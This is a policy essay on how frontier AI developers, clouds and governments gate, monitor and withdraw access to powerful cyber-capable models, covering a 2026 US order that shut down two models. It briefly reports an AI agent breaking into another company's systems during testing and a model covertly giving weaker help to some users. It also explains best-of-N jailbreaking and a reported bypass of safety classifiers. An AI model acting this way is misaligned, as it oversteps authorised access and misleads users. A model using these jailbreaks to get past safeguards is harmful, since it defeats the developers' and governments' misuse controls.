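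Anthropic chose organisations based on how much damage a successful attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well it applied these criteria.

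By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. That is a reason to favour organisations that maintain software over those that would only find more flaws.

Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. If 300,000 applied and each review took five hours, the reviews would take more than 800 people a full year. A programme that large has to rely on standard forms and automated checks, and to give most applicants less than the full model.

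On 6 October, Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos 5.1 and divided the program into three tiers. Existing Glasswing members will move to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that customers on paid plans can apply, including those who use Claude through a cloud platform.

| Route | Who can get in | What they must show | What they get |
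|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Software on which many people depend, and adequate security | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's verification programme, since October | Security professionals on paid plans | Legitimate security work | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | For individuals, verified identity and a well-protected account; for companies, their security skills and planned work | Fewer refusals on some general models |
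| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The same as for companies above, to a higher standard | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | A security set-up that OpenAI has verified | A specialised hacking model |

The developers themselves decide which users to approve. OpenAI tells customers that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic said it would expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government".

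The government was more directly involved in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI first released the model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Lawfare, it limited the release at the government's request. The June order against Anthropic's models also later included an exemption for trusted partners. Sharing names lets officials object to a customer without issuing a licence or publishing a standard. But a company denied access may never learn whether the developer or the government excluded it, and it has no formal decision to challenge.

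### Keeping the list on every cloud

Glasswing's partners could reach Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock at first offered it in one region, in Virginia, and only to organisations on an allow-list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the company's account managers contacted those organisations, so nobody could sign up from the catalogue. Foundry's public catalogue also described the model as a gated preview, with priority for defensive work (Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026)).

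Developers approve organisations, but cloud platforms give access to individual accounts, and a large bank may have hundreds of them. Somebody has to match each approved organisation to its accounts on every platform and keep the lists consistent. If one cloud admits a subsidiary that the others refuse, the subsidiary will use that cloud. OpenAI reduces the problem by tying its approval to a named organisation and workspace. Companies that use its models through their own software must also switch on Daybreak for particular projects.

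Access restrictions also have to prevent approved customers from passing the model on. OpenAI forbids them to resell Daybreak, build it into products for their own customers or relay outside requests to it. If customers obey, these rules close the reseller gap in the earlier example of three clouds.

Approved customers can also lose control of their accounts. Suppose 200 organisations each give 50 employees access, and thieves take over one account in 1,000 each year. About ten accounts would then be stolen each year, even if the developer had judged every organisation correctly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials. OpenAI asks individuals to use hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is signing in, and it accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network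 addresses that the customer has registered.

According to a headline in the trade publication VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos days after its launch. If the report is right, Glasswing's access controls were too loose even with only about 50 approved organisations and direct help from the developer, which is a poor sign for programmes with thousands of members.

In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan code for business customers in a product called Claude Security, and said that partners would build it into their own tools. This shares the model's skills more widely without giving more people direct access to it. Customers see the model's findings but can't give it instructions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains. Someone who stole such an account couldn't direct the model to break into a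 network, but could perhaps submit the code of a widely used free program and read a list of its flaws. A company offering such scans should therefore check that customers have a right to test the code they submit.

### The dispute over logs

A developer that approves the wrong customer, or whose classifiers miss a request, can still catch the misuse later if records were kept. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 serves this purpose and also covers Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

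If each version has a probability *q* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *N* versions does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With *q* at 1 in 200, a filter that judges each request alone has about a 92% chance of letting at least one of 500 tries through, whereas several hundred refusals on one account would be easy to spot. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports OpenAI's example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an honest researcher.

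Many businesses had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data from model developers. The security firm Securosis argued that the requirement to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic removed the reason to buy through AWS, because AWS was no longer a neutral party between the customer and the developer.

AWS told customers that their data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis thought both might be true, if Anthropic's reviewers read data that remained on AWS's machines. Customers in regulated industries would still have to tell their own clients that another company could read the data, and revise their contracts.

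Securosis also criticised the launch. Anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole AWS account with one command, and AWS had not yet published the setting that would let a security team block the change. AWS later advised customers to keep Fable 5 in separate projects, according to InfoQ.

The complaint about the launch is hard to answer, since AWS could have released the blocking control first. The complaint about neutrality was weaker in June, when customers could keep using every other Claude model on the old terms. It has grown stronger because the rule applies to models based on their capability, and each new generation brings more models under it. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models.

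Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The policy then came under competitive pressure on 19 August, when OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The text stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

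About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Fable 5.1. The records are stored in the customer's cloud storage, Anthropic's software scans them, and any warning goes to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable without retention in the meantime. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the original policy an unforced error. However, the policy led both companies to develop ways to detect patterns without reading customers' text, which neither had offered before June.

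### Who should do the monitoring

The dispute leaves four ways of dividing the work.

| Who checks for misuse | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can compare traffic from every cloud and update its classifiers quickly | Can read the secrets of customers, some of whom may be its competitors |
| The cloud | Already holds the customer's data, and knows its payments and network addresses | Can't see what the same attacker does on another cloud |
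| Both, with the text in the cloud and the developer's software scanning it | Combines the two kinds of knowledge while the text stays put | The companies must agree who acts on a warning |
| The customer, using the developer's software | Confidential text stays in-house, and the customer knows its own staff | Fails if the customer is the attacker |

Letting the customer review its own use is reasonable when a large bank uses Fable 5. The bank has a known identity, the classifiers still block dangerous requests, and the bank has a strong interest in finding out about a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The same arrangement would be a mistake for an unfamiliar company using a model without those blocks, because if the company were a front for hackers, the warnings would go to them.

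For a restricted model, either the developer or the cloud has to receive the warning as well. OpenAI's scheme does this, and approved customers who want no retention must set it up before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Sending the developer a small flow of warnings while leaving the text where it is seems the best compromise so far. The developer would still need a way to ask for the text when a warning looked serious, and the customer might refuse. The contract should say that a customer who refuses will lose access.

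### Taking approval back

A developer can withdraw a model from everyone with one instruction to each cloud provider. To remove one approved user, it has to find every account the user holds with every seller, which is another reason to match organisations to accounts carefully at the start. OpenAI also lets approvals end when it withdraws a product. Only existing customers may use GPT-5.5-Cyber, and on 1 February 2027 OpenAI will remove the model's preview from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model.

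Revoking a user's access stops new requests, but the user keeps what they have already learned. A partner that leaves Glasswing may still hold a list of unfixed flaws. Agreements therefore need to cover findings as well as accounts, for example by requiring partners to report flaws to the software's maintainers within a fixed time.

### Proposals for public tiers

Researchers proposed controlled access well before Glasswing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises this earlier work. Irene Solaiman described release as a scale from fully closed to fully open. Toby Shevlane recommended "structured access", in which a developer offers a model through an interface where it can monitor users and cut them off. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues favoured staged release and gated access for the most capable models. All of these approaches left decisions about access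 to the developer.

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which AI systems. The first tier of access, for learning, would be open to anyone, even anonymously. The second, for research and development, would require registration and, as models became more capable, identity checks. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and nobody could download them.

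A system's tier would be the highest of its ratings for capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it a teaching tool.

This rule would change far more than Glasswing did. Fable 5 is a frontier model regardless of what its classifiers block, so it would apparently belong in the third tier, and the public would lose access to it. Users of many coding agents would lose access too, because working autonomously for long periods also pushes a system towards that tier. The present practice of restricting a dangerous ability and selling the rest excludes fewer people, but it depends more on classifiers, which a determined user may get past. Restricting access to the whole model still works when a classifier fails.

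Toh and Jain make a better case for independent decision-makers. A developer that chooses its own users has commercial reasons to admit good customers, and nobody checks its choices. Toh and Jain compare the international body they want to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. But the IETF doesn't decide who may go online, and an AI body would need legal powers to control access to models. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

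### Whether gates favour large companies

Glasswing's first partners were mostly very large, and several compete with companies that had to wait. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos Preview in April, but a small commercial rival outside the programme appears to have had no open way to apply for a Mythos model until October. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying is easier for a company that already has people in Washington and a large contract with the developer.

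Developers can also restrict access to protect themselves. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help to people who were building frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and said it didn't want to speed up the people most willing to break its terms. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limit visible. Full help with this work might well be dangerous, since it could help rivals build powerful models without safeguards. But the limit also slows honest competitors, and Anthropic has an interest in describing both effects as safety benefits.

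Anthropic can reply that attacks on widely used software do the most damage and that large companies maintain much of that software, so a list based on possible harm will include many of them. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April, let maintainers of free software apply separately, and added a $35 million fund in August. The advantage may be short-lived, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

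These replies justify admitting big companies first, but not keeping the list secret or leaving small security firms without a way to apply for six months, even though those firms may protect the hospitals and town councils that large vendors neglect. OpenAI's route for individuals helps somewhat, but it goes no further than Daybreak Blue. A fairer process would publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and explain refusals. It would also let small firms share the cost of the required security, perhaps by using the model on a cloud machine that the provider has already secured.

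## Withdrawing a model that is already in use

Withdrawing a model that the public already uses interrupts all its users' work at once, whereas revoking one customer's approval affects only that customer. The disruption can be severe when an order excludes people the developer cannot identify, as happened with the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### From launch to shutdown and back

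Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, according to press reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

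The is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

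Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. AWS cut off its own customers at Anthropic's request. A copy of the AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) is timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, without a time zone.

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Daily talks continued until Friday 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It did not mention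 Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5, which lacked the classifiers, but needed a licence to use Fable 5, which had them.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days and unavailable for more than two weeks.

### What the two sides said

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

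Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which, as the company understood it, consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost no models, because none can yet fully prevent such jailbreaks.

The two sides also disagree about what warning Anthropic received. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, while Nolan's source said nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the officials discussed a jailbreak on the phone without explaining what they feared from it.

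An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level of capability. That answers Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 only if the jailbreak unlocked abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks, and neither side has published a test that would show whether it did. The terms of release slightly support Anthropic's side. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Lutnick said he acted because Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick did not list fixing the jailbreak, although Anthropic may have done so privately.

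Evidence that an adversary was already using the technique would have been a better reason for haste. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of using it, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with it. Officials also reportedly worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with close links to China. That would justify removing the company as a partner, but hardly withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

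Some critics suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That ruling concerned a separate dispute and does not show why Commerce acted in June.

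### Amazon's part

Amazon has invested in Anthropic, sells its models and supplies it with computing power. It also reported the bypass to the government and then had to cut off its own customers.

Amazon stood to lose money on its Anthropic shares and its sales, which makes its warning more believable than the same warning from a company with no stake in Anthropic. But Amazon also develops its own models. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback, and Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

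A cloud provider is well placed to find such problems, and a rule that discouraged it from reporting them would be a mistake. The trouble in June was that Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had led to the order. A tester should send the developer the same written report it sends the government, with enough detail to reproduce the result. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers could instead become less open with the government because they fear what it will do with the information.

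### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

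Neither provision had supported an order like this before. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, yet the letter applied worldwide, to civilians as well as spies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

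Commerce also had to treat the model itself as controlled "technology", whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggested that if Fable 5 writes an attack, its answer might be information needed to use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. But the letter restricted the two models and did not mention their answers. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS's published opinions on cloud services.

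Four members of the House, two from each party, also asked about procedure in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

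Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, when the letter was still secret. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and the Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Sanctions law would have been no easier to use, because although it covers some cloud services, it forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an is-informed letter.

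### Legion's lawsuit

An Anthropic customer, not Anthropic itself, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so they would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Legion called the harm existential and said it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

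That was probably an exaggeration, since the company could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Its legal arguments were stronger. In its complaint in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

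Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The judge therefore never decided whether either legal ground was sound, and Commerce could cite both again.

Anthropic had more at stake but good reasons not to sue. It had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the listing. It was also fighting the Pentagon in court. A law on emergency withdrawals therefore can't rely on the developer to challenge a bad order. The law should let affected customers ask for a hearing within days, and let the judge finish the case even after the government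 lifts the order.

### A checklist for an emergency withdrawal

The four House members' questions cover much of what the June letter left out. The table combines them with the other problems of that month in a checklist.

| The order should specify | June 2026 | Better practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Every foreign person worldwide | Groups the developer can already identify |
| What they lose | Two entire models | The dangerous ability, or the whole model if no narrower block works |
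| When | At once, reportedly within 90 minutes | A deadline for each stage |
| Who keeps access | Nobody at first; chosen American organisations after 14 days | Testers, repair staff and critical users on a list agreed in advance |
| Why | No reason in the letter | Written evidence for the developer and a public summary |
| When it ends | "Until further notice" | An expiry date, and conditions for lifting it sooner |
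| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A named official, with prompt review by a court |

The June order would have been difficult to apply even if Anthropic had checked users' passports. Under the export regulations, a lawful permanent resident of the United States isn't a foreign person, so a French citizen with a green card could use Fable 5, but a French student in Ohio without one couldn't. Both would show a French passport, so Anthropic would also have needed immigration papers from a customer base that it counted in the hundreds of millions.

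An order limited to the countries in section 744.22 would have been easier to apply but might have added little, since Anthropic already prohibits access from China. People who evade that ban with a VPN or a front company would have evaded the order too. More useful categories are accounts with verified identities, organisations with a contract, and new accounts with neither. The developer has to record this information before an emergency, because it can't collect it in an evening. Lutnick's second letter used the simplest category, a list of named organisations.

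**A staged cut-off.** The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much help an attacker could get elsewhere. Let *h* be the harm that misuse of the model would do each day, *r* the share of that harm that attackers would do anyway with other models, and *c* the daily loss to lawful users from the shutdown. The shutdown is worthwhile if

*h*(1 − *r*) > *c*.

If *h* is $300 million and *c* is $100 million, a complete shutdown is worthwhile only when *r* is below two-thirds. Sacks's account implies a low *r* and Anthropic's implies a high one, so the decision depends on the fact they disputed.

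If verified customers keep their access, and they account for three-quarters of the value to lawful users but only 5% of the harm, the cost of the restriction falls to $25 million a day and the harm it could prevent falls to $285 million. The restriction is then worthwhile as long as *r* is below about 91%. These figures are invented, and thieves can steal verified accounts, but a partial cut-off is a sensible first step while officials and the developer still disagree about the evidence.

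Blocking one kind of request is another possible first step, though it would have been awkward in June because asking a model to read code and fix its flaws is ordinary programming. Anthropic could have sent all such requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests that its classifiers flagged. Everyone except programmers could then have kept Fable 5.

Public notice of a shutdown gives attackers a reason to act before access ends, and some can finish in an afternoon. The government can instead warn the developer and cloud providers privately, cut off unverified accounts without notice, and give identified customers a day or two to move their work.

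Customers need time to adjust when a model is withdrawn because they may not know where they use it. Some software switches automatically to a developer's newest model, and a customer's supplier may route requests to that model without the customer noticing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace these connections, check what their systems fall back on, and record when they lost access and what they used instead. Other Claude models stayed available, but a regulated business may have to test a substitute before using it.

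The order also cut off people who could have helped solve the problem. Rozenshtein noted that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the models, and the exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff came two weeks later. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Trusted foreign testers and the operators of foreign hospitals and power grids belong on any list of exempt users. Leaving them off also does lasting harm, since several European politicians took the shutdown as proof that their countries need models Washington can't switch off.

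The government could have published its legal basis, the type of danger and what Anthropic had to do about it, while withholding the working jailbreak, which would help attackers. Just Security argued that such guidance would also end speculation that Commerce had singled Anthropic out. As part of the settlement, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. A government could tie each stage of a cut-off to a score on that scale. If Amazon had reported the jailbreak, someone else would have to confirm the score.

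Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic therefore got its models back without learning what would cause it to lose them again. The government, which holds the evidence, would have to justify continuing the controls if each order expired after two weeks unless renewed with written findings. UK service restriction orders must already specify an expiry date or period.

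### Whether the result is a licensing system

In October, Conner (2026) described the current arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He makes the fuller case in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration withdrew Anthropic's models and then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which it reportedly cleared for a broad launch on 8 July. Conner argues that these steps together create a licensing regime, though no single one does, because the executive now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may follow. His employer often criticises the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

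The main objection is that the law does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, rules out using its review process as a mandatory licence. A developer that skips the review breaks no rule until Commerce sends it a letter, and a court might strike the letter down. Under a real licensing law, releasing a model without a licence would be illegal from the start.

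That difference matters less in practice than on paper. The administration official who spoke to Axios in June also said that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Few developers would test that statement in court when the government can shut down their best product by letter at short notice. Conner is therefore right about the effect on the leading developers, although his evidence is one withdrawal and one delayed launch. The system also lacks the protections that licensing laws usually give applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written refusals and an appeal.

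Only the outline of the voluntary framework is public. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the June order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is "covered". The developer of a covered model may give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the full delay can exceed 30 days because public release usually comes after the partner stage.

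The administration says it finished the framework at the start of August. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for its release, says the framework covers models whose developers don't publish their code (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

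Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the test classified and publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that BIS could list models above stated technical limits in an existing temporary category under export law, which would apply the same rule to every developer.

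No public information indicates that the framework covers models already on sale. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In July, after an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems during testing, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner calls the bill an early attempt to address the problem.

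## Removing AI apps and downloadable models from stores and hosting sites

Anthropic could obey the June order because it and its cloud partners ran the models. An app store or model-hosting site usually only distributes software or files, and it can stop distributing them. Governments turn to stores and hosts mostly when the developer is abroad and doesn't cooperate.

### What removal stops

When Apple or Google removes an app from one country's store, new users with accounts in that country can't install it, and existing users get no more updates. Installed copies and the app's website keep working. The app also stays in other countries' stores, which some people reach by changing the country on their account. Android users can also install an app from a file on a website. Apple allows something similar in only a few places, notably the EU.

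Most apps get worse without updates, because they become incompatible with new versions of the phone's operating system and nobody repairs their security flaws. A chatbot app gets worse more slowly because its model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can improve it without updating the app.

App store operators can also disable or remove apps that people have already installed. In 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook used for its internal apps, which stopped those apps from working on employees' phones. Google can remotely delete harmful apps from Android phones. Both companies have mostly used these powers against malware and developers who break their rules.

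### The TikTok law

The clearest legal duty on app stores and hosting companies comes from the US *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, which Congress passed in April 2024. The Act makes it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update an app controlled by a foreign adversary, but not to use one. Because it covers hosting companies, it also applies to those running the servers that support copies already on people's phones. The Act named the video app TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, which had 270 days to sell.

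US Congress set the penalty at up to $5,000 for each American user involved. TikTok had more than 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. A store that supplied the app to only 1% of them would have risked a penalty of up to $8.5 billion.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January, two days before the ban began. Bomboy (2025), in *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*, quotes the Court's acknowledgement that the app gave Americans a distinctive outlet for expression, but the Court accepted Congress's worry about the data China could collect through it. Enforcement was already in doubt. President Biden was leaving the matter to his successor, Donald Trump, who was considering an order to keep the app running, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality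 of Law* (2025).

TikTok shut down its US service on the night of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The next day Trump promised that companies would not be punished for helping TikTok, and its hosting companies brought it back within hours. Apple and Google restored the app on 13 February, after receiving written assurances from the Attorney General. It was missing from the stores for 26 days, though existing users lost access for less than a day. During those weeks TikTok offered Android users an installation file on its own website.

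Congress had imposed about as strong a duty as an app store could face in the TikTok law, but Trump postponed enforcement five times, until ByteDance handed most of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in January 2026. In letters that became public in July 2025, the government told companies including Apple and Google that they had broken no law, and it gave up any claims against them. Some lawyers doubted that a president could waive a statute this way, and a later government could sue within five years of a violation. Apple and Google evidently thought the risk acceptable once they had the promise in writing.

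The law could cover other apps, since the president can designate any website or application that meets certain criteria, according to the US Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*. One criterion is that users can see content made by other users. A plain chatbot doesn't offer this, so the law may not cover the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Court's reasoning about data would apply well to such an app, since people type medical and business secrets into it. That reasoning wouldn't apply to DeepSeek's open-weight models when an American company runs them on its own servers, because then no data goes to China.

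### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's app reached the top of the download charts in January 2025, and privacy regulators in Europe and Asia soon objected to how it handled users' data.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied a day later that it had never entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law didn't apply to it, and that it had itself removed the app from the Italian stores. On 30 January, the Garante found that the app was gone from both stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, but did not issue an order to Apple or Google. La Via Italia reported that installed copies kept working and that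 stores elsewhere in the EU and in Britain still offered the app.

A similar removal in South Korea achieved more. DeepSeek agreed with the country's privacy commission to suspend new downloads from 15 February. The analytics firm WiseApp Retail had estimated that about 1.2 million South Koreans used the app in one week of January, making it the country's second most popular chatbot after ChatGPT. Existing users could keep using the app, and the commission could only advise them not to enter personal information. In April, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

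DeepSeek's app was absent from South Korean app stores for 72 days. If people replace their phones every three years on average and lose a removed app when they do, about 7% of installed copies, or some 80,000, would have disappeared in that time. The actual number was probably lower, because many people copy their apps to a new phone from the old one. The suspension mattered because DeepSeek wanted new South Korean users enough to change its policy, whereas it had told Italy that it had no plans for the Italian market.

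In Germany, Apple and Google had to decide for themselves whether to remove DeepSeek's app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. When DeepSeek did none of these, the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to both companies on 27 June as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then Taiwan and Australia were also acting against DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025).

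Apple and Google refused to block the DeepSeek app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announces a complaint through the stores' own appeal procedure and mentions out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible next step. The app had passed 50 million downloads on Google Play worldwide by July, according to PC Gamer's *The transfer of user data by DeepSeek to China is unlawful* (2025).

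Companies that receive a notice usually remove the reported item before investigating, but only if ignoring the notice is risky. Here the risk was fairly low. An Article 16 notice doesn't oblige a platform to remove anything. It makes the platform aware of an alleged violation, which can expose it to liability if the allegation is right.

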